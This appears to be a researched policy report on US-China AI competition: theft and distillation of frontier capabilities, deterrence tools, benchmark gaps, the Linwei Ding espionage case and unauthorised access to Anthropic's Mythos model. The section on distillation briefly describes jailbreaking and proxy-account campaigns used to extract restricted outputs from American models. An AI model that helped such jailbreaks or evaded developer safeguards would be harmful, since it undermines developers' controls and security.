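# US-China competition over advanced AI and the problem of deterring theft of frontier capabilities

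## What are the United States and China competing for, and what is there to steal?

The United States and China lead the world in advanced artificial intelligence, and each government wants its own developers to be ahead. American companies build the most capable systems, while Chinese companies are some months behind and have far less computing power. American officials, developers and analysts say that Chinese actors catch up partly by taking American capabilities, which they do by breaking into networks, recruiting insiders, and training Chinese models on the outputs of American ones. Many of them add that the consequences are too small to give these actors a reason to stop. The "deterrence gap" is this claimed shortfall between what the actors gain and the consequences they can expect.

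### The stakes and the competitors

In July 2025 the Trump administration opened *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI. It reasoned that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Both governments treat AI leadership as a national security priority, the House Select Committee on China wrote in *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), and China's plans go back a decade. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China should master the core technologies and build a hardware and software system entirely under Chinese control. The Five-Year Plan that China's legislature passed in March 2026 promises "extraordinary measures" in AI and quantum technology, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). The plan also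 prioritizes what the Chinese military calls "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and unmanned systems, Janes reported.

Advanced AI already has military value in cyber operations. Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission in April 2026 that the leading models had begun to give a tactical advantage there. One company's AI had found more software flaws than any human on a public bug-hunting ranking. Anthropic was then keeping its Mythos model from general release, and Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, inferred that China would have to steal Mythos to find out what it could do. Armed forces also use commercial models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that a Chinese firm has worked on a DeepSeek-powered system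 with the army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan.

The economic competition is partly over who supplies AI to the rest of the world. Lohn argues that cheap Chinese models undercut the market for American AI services and weaken the leverage that Washington would otherwise have as the world's supplier. But the two governments want somewhat different things from the technology. In testimony to Congress on China's efforts to take American AI, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across the full range of tasks (Chan 2026).

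RAND (2024), an American research organisation, uses "frontier model" to mean one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. Three American companies compete at that frontier, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They are followed by xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, which is better known for designing the chips that most of the others use. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) came out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI and MiniMax are the other start-ups named repeatedly in American accusations. The large technology companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei all have their own models, and the food-delivery company Meituan has had one since June 2026.

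How far Chinese models trail American ones depends on the measure. Across dozens of tests, China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, which also puts American computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggested in November 2026 that the lag might stretch to nine months. At that time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on one composite index of AI performance, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

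### What a frontier capability consists of

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), names three main inputs to a modern AI system: compute (the chips and data centres that train and run it), data, and algorithms. Training turns these inputs into model weights, the learned numbers that encode what the model can do. All of this depends on skilled people. Some of these things can be copied perfectly and others not at all, which determines what a thief can hope to steal.

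The most obvious target is a model's weights, which can be copied as a file. RAND reported in 2024 that frontier models' weights took up terabytes, and noted that this size makes a theft easier to detect. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. RAND estimated that running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief still needs enough chips to run it and needs to know its architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which an engineer may be able to work out from the weights themselves. Training costs have since risen. CNAS puts a large training run at hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 and cites a projection of more than $1 billion by 2027.

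Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to design and train models. They are much smaller than weights and much harder to secure, because they are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories. Participants in a RAND workshop said that some of the most important ideas in the field could leak through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, algorithmic progress halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold reduction each year. A developer who learned a rival's last twelve months of such improvements at once would gain roughly as much as by tripling its stock of chips.

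A stolen weight file provides a working model immediately, while a stolen secret is useful only to an organisation with the compute, data and engineers to apply it. For such an organisation, the secret can be more valuable than any single model because it improves every model that follows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Anyone who had obtained this method before it was published could have made each of their later models far more usable.

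Training data is as easy to copy as any other file, but much of it is hardly secret. RAND noted in 2024 that developers scrape data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. Data that developers commission from experts or generate with their own models is scarcer, and CNAS judges that China's industry for producing expert data is relatively underdeveloped.

Chips are different because they cannot be copied over a network. A thief can take a design, but manufacturing it at the leading edge requires machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and the American and Dutch governments have kept the most advanced of these out of China since 2019. Blueprints for such a machine would not be enough, because keeping one running, Lohn told the commission, takes teams of engineers with decades of experience. Training a large model also depends on experience, though to a lesser degree.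 People who have this experience can change employers or countries and take what they know with them.

### Five ways to acquire it

A Chinese developer or agency that wants an American capability has five broad routes to it.

- Network intrusion: hackers enter the computers of a developer or one of its suppliers without permission and copy what they find.
- Insiders: an employee or contractor with legitimate access passes files or knowledge to an outside party.
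- Unauthorised distillation: a developer puts huge numbers of questions to a rival's model, against the owner's rules, and trains its own model on the answers.
- Smuggled or rented chips: a company gets restricted American chips through front companies, or pays to use them in a data centre outside China.
- Lawful means: a company hires experienced researchers, reads published papers, and downloads open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run.

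American politicians often call all of this theft, but the law does not. The House Select Committee on China concedes that it uses "steal" in a broad strategic sense, and that existing law does not clearly cover some of the conduct it describes. Hacking into a company and smuggling are both crimes. An insider who takes trade secrets to benefit a foreign state commits economic espionage, and a former Google engineer was convicted of this in January 2026. But Chinese companies were largely free to rent chips abroad, because American export rules depended on where a chip was shipped, not on who used it. The Commerce Department has since tightened the rules for data centres that lend chips to Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware.

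The United States and China also acquire AI capabilities from each other lawfully. Lohn notes that Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models and that major American companies use these models, partly because they can run them on their own servers.

### Why distillation is not a break-in

Distillation is a standard technique for training one model on the outputs of another. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells distillation tools to customers. It is unauthorised when the source model's owner forbids it, and the cases that worry US officials usually involve false or resold accounts. American agencies call large cases "industrial-scale".

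A distiller queries the model as any customer does. It sends a question over the internet, the model computes an answer on its owner's machines, and the distiller saves the question and answer, repeating this perhaps millions of times. The weights stay on those machines throughout. The distiller deceives the owner about who it is and what the answers are for. CNAS describes these campaigns as an abuse of commercial services that involves no malware or network intrusion, and Lohn likewise says that they exploit a model's normal operation.

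Press reports often blur the distinction between distillation and breaking into networks. On 23 April 2026 the White House science office issued a memorandum accusing entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) said that foreign entities were "cracking into" American networks to extract AI models. But in the passage that Asia Times quoted, Michael Kratsios, who wrote the memorandum, described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model reveals what its developer told it to withhold. Both are ways of misusing a service that is open to paying customers.

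The difference between stealing a model's weights and distilling the model matters because the two acts call for different defences and different laws. Even if a company guards its weights perfectly, a rival can copy capabilities by training a model on its product's outputs, though the imitation may fall well short of the original. Lohn considers it uncertain whether distillation violates the main federal anti-hacking statute, copyright law or the law on economic espionage, while CNAS thinks that using fraudulent credentials may well amount to wire fraud. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress rests on distillation.

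### Deterrence and the agencies that would supply it

There are two ways to deter someone from acting. Deterrence by denial makes the act harder or less likely to succeed. For example, a developer can isolate the machines that hold its weights, or close suspicious accounts before a distiller collects much. Deterrence by punishment relies on a credible threat of penalties afterwards, such as prosecution or sanctions.

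Punishment depends on attribution: establishing who carried out an act and whether a state directed it or knew of it. Denial needs much less attribution, since security measures can stop a thief of any nationality. With distillation, even identifying who did it can be hard, because resellers pass Chinese users' requests to American models under their own credentials. Establishing the state's role is harder still. Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with the security services, but that duty does not show that Beijing ordered any particular campaign.

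The American debate centres on two penalties, the Entity List and blocking sanctions. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that need a licence, usually refused, to receive American technology. Zhipu has been on it since January 2025. The department does not currently treat answers from an online model as a controlled item, so an American company might still lawfully serve a listed customer. Blocking sanctions go much further. The Treasury freezes a party's assets in the United States and bars Americans from dealing with it, usually under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that such sanctions would cover payments, hosting and licensing, and could cause problems for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. The proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft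 Act of 2026 (Model Theft Act) would have officials identify foreign distillers and consider them for the Entity List, and would authorise the president to block their property.

No single American body is in charge. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls and the Entity List. The Treasury administers sanctions and can warn banks about suspect payment networks. The Justice Department prosecutes hackers, smugglers and insiders, and the FBI investigates them and leads counterintelligence inside the United States. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence, can tell companies who is behind an anonymous account or an attack. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps private companies defend their systems, though Lohn described it in April 2026 as understaffed after layoffs.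 The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sets direction but cannot prosecute or sanction anyone. In its April memorandum, it committed the administration to sharing information with AI companies, helping them coordinate their defences, and exploring ways to hold foreign distillers accountable.

H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American counterintelligence had "lagged way behind", partly because counterterrorism drew resources away after 2001. According to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), the White House has directed national security agencies to help protect American AI but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it ordered for quantum research.

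## How does the competition shape what each country builds?

American developers spend heavily to build the most capable models they can, while most Chinese developers concentrate on models that are cheap, free to download and good enough for ordinary work. Two specialists testified in April 2026 that the two countries are running different races. Lohn told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that American companies pursue capability regardless of cost. They hope to build an artificial general intelligence that could replace much of the workforce and improve itself, which would give its owner a runaway advantage. Chinese developers, Lohn said, compete to get their models widely used. Chan (2026) told the House Select Committee on China that Chinese industry and policymakers are racing to make AI more efficient, get it adopted and put it into physical machines, all at the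 same time. They are also trying to make their own chips.

The distinction affects what a Chinese company would want to steal. A company that sells cheap, adequate models can profit from an imitation that falls short of the original. Lohn calls China's incentives to steal mixed. Chip smuggling and distillation continue, but Beijing blocks American AI services with internet filters, and by late April Chinese buyers had taken none of the chips that Washington had cleared for sale months earlier. Lohn suggests that China's leaders fear relying on suppliers who could cut them off in a crisis and on models that carry their designers' political views.

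### Official plans and company ambitions

China's official plans mostly fit this picture. The 2017 national AI plan and the 2025 "AI Plus" initiative aim to apply AI to manufacturing, healthcare, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government services. Robotics is a priority in the current Five-Year Plan and a target for a new $138 billion state venture fund. Chan notes that one Chinese company, Unitree, made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. But Beijing is still pursuing frontier AI as well. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) points out that the Five-Year Plan puts AI first among "frontier technologies", ahead of quantum computing and fusion energy.

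The American plan of July 2025 also has aims beyond building the strongest model. It calls for faster adoption, American open-weight models, and exports of American chips and software to allies. The two governments' stated aims therefore overlap more than the phrase "different races" implies.

Spending differs far more. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. According to Chan, by April 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion that year.

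Some Chinese companies also share the American ambition to reach general intelligence. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about this goal. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Alibaba sells access to its large Qwen 4 model without releasing the weights, much as American companies do.

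These cases suggest that shortages explain a good part of the difference. Chan also lists limited chips and capital as causes, alongside Beijing's priorities. With more chips and capital, some Chinese developers would probably pursue the same goals as American ones.

### From scarce chips to efficient models

Chinese developers have several ways of getting more from each chip. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts" design, which splits a model into sub-networks and sends each token to only a few of them, so a very large model needs no more computation per token than a much smaller one. DeepSeek and Moonshot have also reduced the computation needed for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others in a text. In the original design, this computation rises steeply as texts get longer. DeepSeek's version, which Z.ai has adopted, skips most of the comparisons,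 and Moonshot's can handle texts of up to a million tokens. Another technique, quantization, stores a model's numbers less precisely so that they take up less memory, though very coarse rounding makes the model worse.

American developers use such techniques too, but Chan claims that necessity has made these techniques much more central to Chinese research. That is plausible, although nobody can observe what Chinese engineers would have done with plentiful chips. Distillation is another response to the chip shortage.

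How much cheaper the resulting Chinese models are depends on which American model they are compared with. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models attempt cyberattacks on simulated targets. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $0.28 on tasks that both solved every time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body, instead compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar ability and price. CAISI (2026) found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. So much of the apparent saving comes from comparing a Chinese model with an expensive American flagship.

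The prices of Chinese models may also be unsustainably low. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* cites a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst who described a price war among more than 1,100 Chinese language models and thought the industry might not make a profit until 2030.

American restrictions have also changed China's hardware. Beijing has wanted a domestic chip industry for decades, but Chan argues that American controls under the first Trump administration and then under Biden made it urgent. Before 2023, Nvidia alone held at least 90% of China's AI chip market. In 2025, domestic suppliers held 41%. Developers are now rewriting software to suit Chinese chips. DeepSeek, for example, is moving its code from Nvidia's programming platform to Huawei's.

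### What free Chinese models do to American prices

A company that gives away its model weights loses some revenue but gains users quickly. Chan told Congress that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the maker of the American coding tool Cursor built its own model on a Chinese open-weight one, which made it much cheaper than what OpenAI and Anthropic offer.

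Gul recalls that the rise of DeepSeek in early 2025 wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, placed above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a widely watched ranking of text models and cost 40% less. Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until June 2026.

But the effect on American prices is uneven. The Decoder observed in May 2026 that the top American models kept getting more expensive. Around the same time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he kept wanting models to be cheaper and faster, but that being smarter still seemed to matter most. Chinese competition therefore seems to put the most pressure on prices for routine work, where customers can choose among several adequate models.

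Some American developers may also be responding to Chinese open-weight releases with their own, mostly smaller models. In November 2026, for example, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model that ties with a comparable Qwen model on one index. The most capable American models remain closed. It is hard to tell whether the Chinese releases caused the American ones, since developers have other reasons to publish weights.

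### How far behind are Chinese models?

Analysts usually express the gap between American and Chinese models in months, by asking how long ago an American model first performed as well as a given Chinese one. Apart from CAISI and AISI, the main source of these estimates is Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmark results into a single index.

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
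| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models since January 2026, from any country | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro across five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber skills only | 4 months |
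| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, cyber skills only | 4 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026, citing Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

The July figures for GLM-5.2 follow from the release dates of the American models that it matched in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

CAISI scores models with a method used in school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, weighting five fields equally. On the resulting scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are roughly 14 times as high. V4 Pro performed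 about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

Much of the disagreement between estimates comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own benchmarks imply that V4 Pro was only two months behind. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some non-public ones that developers could not have trained on. On one of these, which required rewriting a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Both scored 96% on a public set of university-run competition mathematics problems, which was too easy to show a difference between them.

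This is also why headlines about percentage gaps mislead. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cited a 2.7% gap from Stanford's AI Index, and Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% in October, based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one benchmark. Yet a month later Claude Fable 5.2 was far ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro on a composite index. Converting a difference in scores into months requires knowing how fast scores on that test rise.

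The gap between open and closed models can look different in months than in index points. In Epoch AI's comparison, open models trailed by four months and eight points. But Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace eight points would take nearly seven months. The two measures probably differ because progress comes in jumps. A new American model widens the gap in points immediately, while the lag in months is still measured from the first closed model to reach the Chinese level. When progress speeds up, the lag in months can therefore stay steady while the difference in ability grows.

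Cyber skills are a good example. AISI found that the lag of open-weight models had narrowed from a range of 6 to 10 months in 2025, but warned that this result did not predict whether they would match the large jumps American models made in April 2026. Kimi K3 did not match them in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could exploit 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. The best American models became able to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

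The measured gap also depends on timing, and is smaller just after a Chinese release than just before the next one. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July but ninth by mid-September, after several American releases, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda because CAISI's chart shows the US-China gap widening, while an independent index showed it holding roughly steady. Still, CAISI's estimate of the gap is close to Epoch AI's average. The best-supported range for the gap in overall ability in 2026 is about six to eight months. The nine-month gap that Tom's Hardware suggested in November is a projection of what tighter controls might do, and nobody has measured it yet.

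### Fear of losing as an argument

American politicians and companies draw opposite conclusions from the small US lead, which David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put at six to nine months in June 2026. After Kimi K3 appeared, Sacks argued that the United States could not risk slowing development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In September, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, quoted in Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*).

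Companies can use the same fear to seek public help. Lohn lists the sacrifices Congress might make for AI: energy and water for data centres, financial guarantees, and relief from rules on construction, privacy and copyright.

But fear of China also supports restrictions. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic that advanced chips and chipmaking tools were the most important factor Washington could control. In June 2026, safety and security concerns had the Trump administration debating how Anthropic should release its two newest models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*.

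In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), tries to combine the two positions. He wants developers to improve models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. But he accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible.

### Critics of the race framing

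Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that any lead over China would be large enough for the United States to feel it could slow down. When Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead needed to be, none had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that the worry no longer depends on measured capability. Benchmarks keep showing China months behind, so people point to other Chinese strengths, and often mistake Beijing's stated ambitions for achievements.

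Qian's examples include electricity and talent. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power cannot replace missing chips. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Qian concludes that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

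Other critics question what winning would mean. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities count, how large a lead must be and how long it must last, and how a slightly better model turns into military dominance when factories, energy and alliances matter too. A writer quoted in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the security dilemma, in which a country may see a rival's defensive steps as aggression and respond in kind, until both are less safe.

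The officials' reply, given in the Action Plan, is that whoever leads sets the standards and gains the benefits. They can add that a Chinese model that is good at hacking is dangerous whether or not its developer ever wanted general intelligence.

That point is sound, but it supports a different policy from simply staying ahead. Remler considers Chinese AI a serious threat, but he thinks framing the competition as a race hides the threat, because officials become complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. He thinks they should ask what Chinese systems can already do and respond to that. The evidence that the two countries are pursuing different goals also weakens the case for putting speed above everything else. If Beijing mainly wants adoption and self-sufficiency, an American slowdown is less likely to give China a decisive victory, though the ambitions of DeepSeek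 and others leave some risk.

### Speed and security inside American companies

If a small lead is so valuable, American companies should guard it closely, but Lohn describes many of them as relative newcomers with little experience of sophisticated espionage, whose businesses depend on giving huge numbers of people access to their technology. In spring 2026, leaked code from Anthropic showed rivals one of the company's defences, a routine for sabotaging models trained to copy its product. A single leak does not prove that haste was to blame.

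Competition among these companies largely sets their pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a race for market share and investors' money, and notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei says that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom on safety. The same incentives plausibly hold back security. A company that delays a product to secure its systems loses customers immediately, whereas the damage from a theft may come later and fall partly on the country as a whole.

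The size of this effect is unclear because the case for it rests on incentives and testimony, not on company spending figures. There is also evidence against it. According to Chhabra, in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners were based in China or other restricted regions, and so gave up their business.

The law adds little pressure. Lohn notes that state laws in California and New York require developers to provide only incident reports and loosely defined cyber defences. He proposes that Congress require companies to prove they can protect their technology before they receive the help they want.

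## What have intruders and insiders taken from American AI developers?

In the best-documented theft from an American AI developer, Google software engineer Linwei Ding copied thousands of pages about the company's AI supercomputers while preparing a start-up in China. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to help the Chinese government. Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights. Outsiders gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in April 2026, but no public evidence connects them to China.

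### What Linwei Ding copied

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on "clustering", which links thousands of chips to train one model. Modern models are too large for a single chip, and clustering can cut training time from years to weeks. The Wire China, which followed the trial, dates the first theft to 21 May 2022, when Ding uploaded 129 files of copied work material to a personal account. That same month he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that needed a chief technology officer. Within about three months he had uploaded nearly 600 documents, and by December 2023 he had uploaded more than 14,000 pages. Prosecutors counted 105 trade secrets in 2,425 of those pages.

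The secrets Ding took covered the design of Google's own AI chips, the software that lets those chips exchange data, the software that coordinates thousands of them, and a custom network card, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft*. This was knowledge of how to run training on a huge scale, and it did not include model weights.

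Rongshu offered Ding the job at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month. In August 2022 its chairman asked whether Ding could tell the staff about Google's internal document library. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge was not confidential after they left their job. By then he had uploaded hundreds of the documents.

Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and set up his own company, Zhisuan. He applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme that pays $300,000 for 7% of each company, with a product video and a reference in the name of a Google vice-president. Prosecutors said that the video showed Google's technology and that Ding had created the vice-president's email account. On stage in Beijing in November 2023, he offered investors a copy of Google's platform, upgraded and adapted to Chinese conditions.

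### How Google found out

Google nearly missed this. In early December 2023, its security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files and suspected he might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues. On a call with an investigator, Ding said he had no other job, and he signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. The investigator closed the case. Ding was in China during the call, and an intern in California was swiping Ding's badge to make it look as if he was at the office.

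At the end of the month, someone outside Google told the company about the Beijing presentation. Google cut off Ding's access about an hour later, then went through his uploads and called the FBI. Agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, a day before he was due to fly back to Beijing.

Google's witnesses testified that its systems record about six million uploads and downloads a day, and that Ding had copied the files in a way that removed labels the monitoring software relied on. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence intelligence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, called Google's work against insider threats "horrific". He also found Ding unusually blatant in advertising what he had taken; an engineer who copied the same files and kept quiet might well have caught that flight.

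### From fourteen convictions to seven

Prosecutors sorted the secrets into seven categories and charged Ding with two counts for each, one of theft of trade secrets and one of economic espionage. A theft count carries up to 10 years in prison and an espionage count up to 15. For espionage, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The jury heard 11 days of evidence and argument and took less than three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts.

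Law360's *USA v. Ding* records that in April 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country. On 20 August 2026 he let the seven theft convictions stand and threw out the seven for espionage, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

The timing of the evidence seems to have mattered a good deal. Chhabria's order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, concerns what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, when he took the secrets. But much of the evidence tying him to the Chinese state is from later. In November 2023 he met Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, and reported that it would invest 10 million yuan in Zhisuan on certain conditions. Around December he applied to a government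 talent programme in Shanghai and promised to help China build world-class computing infrastructure. Those contacts are weak evidence of what he intended a year earlier. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* adds that the case tied Ding to Chinese companies, which the law does not treat as the government.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay about $190,000 in restitution and a fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500, while Mint reports $25,000. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*. The probation office had recommended six months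 at most, and the defence three months of home confinement.

Judge Chhabria told the court that Ding had made a "systematic, brazen effort" to steal, and that a sentence without prison was hard to accept, partly because others needed to be deterred. But in his August ruling, the judge had called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

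Both sides are appealing: the Justice Department wants the espionage convictions reinstated, and Ding is contesting his conviction for theft. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three Chinese entities linked to MiraclePlus. It accused Zhisuan of knowingly taking part in, or benefiting from, significant theft of trade secrets, an accusation that does not require a link to the Chinese government. The Treasury's listing of one MiraclePlus fund, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), freezes the fund's property and forbids Americans to deal with it except to import goods. Ding's lawyers had already told the court that Zhisuan was defunct, so the sanctions probably hurt MiraclePlus most. China's commerce ministry responded that the country's AI achievements had "nothing to do with" stealing trade secrets, according to Associated Press'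 *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

China probably did not gain much. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them, although the U.S. Department of Justice says he downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023. An expert witness for the defence thought it "very implausible" that anyone could rebuild even part of Google's system from the 105 documents. The witness was testifying on Ding's behalf, but long before the trial a recruiter had passed on a similar doubt from a Chinese company. The company worried that Google's engineers might adapt badly elsewhere because Google's systems were so specific to Google.

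### Access to Mythos through a supplier

Unlike Ding's slow theft as an employee, the Mythos incident of April 2026 involved a contractor and happened quickly. Anthropic had announced the model that month and offered it only to a small group of companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. On the day of the announcement, a few members of a private chat group that hunts for unreleased AI models also began using it. They later gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, The Next Web reports. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), and the group had apparently guessed where the model was hosted from the way Anthropic named its earlier models.

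The group used Mythos regularly but only for harmless tasks such as building websites, reportedly to avoid attracting Anthropic's attention. After Bloomberg published the story, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating. It told CBS News that it had found no breach outside a supplier's systems (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). The company does not appear to have announced the outcome of the investigation.

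Nothing suggests that the group copied the model. It could query Mythos only while its access lasted, whereas a thief with the weights could run the model indefinitely on other machines. But temporary access through a supplier would be enough for a basic assessment. This qualifies the argument Lohn made to Congress's US-China commission, nine days after the story broke, that China would have to steal Mythos to learn what it could do. A foreign intelligence service that obtained such access would be very unlikely to demonstrate it to journalists.

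Suppliers also create a risk because they hold developers' data. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces part of what the group knew about Anthropic to an earlier theft from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI systems. Hackers reportedly took about four terabytes of data, described mostly as job candidates' personal information. But Mercor also handles data from AI developers, and Meta paused its contracts with Mercor after the breach. Tom's Hardware attributes the attack to the hacking group Lapsus$ and mentions no government.

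In October 2026, researchers at Cathedral, an outside organisation, used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's systems in less than 12 hours, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a news digest and so a fairly weak source. The researchers reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. Anthropic said that it had detected part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it closed the access the same day, and that nobody had reached its source code or model weights. This is reassuring about the weights but less so about algorithmic secrets, because developers discuss some of them in chat messages. It is unclear whether any of the Slack messages reached concerned research.

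### No confirmed theft of model weights

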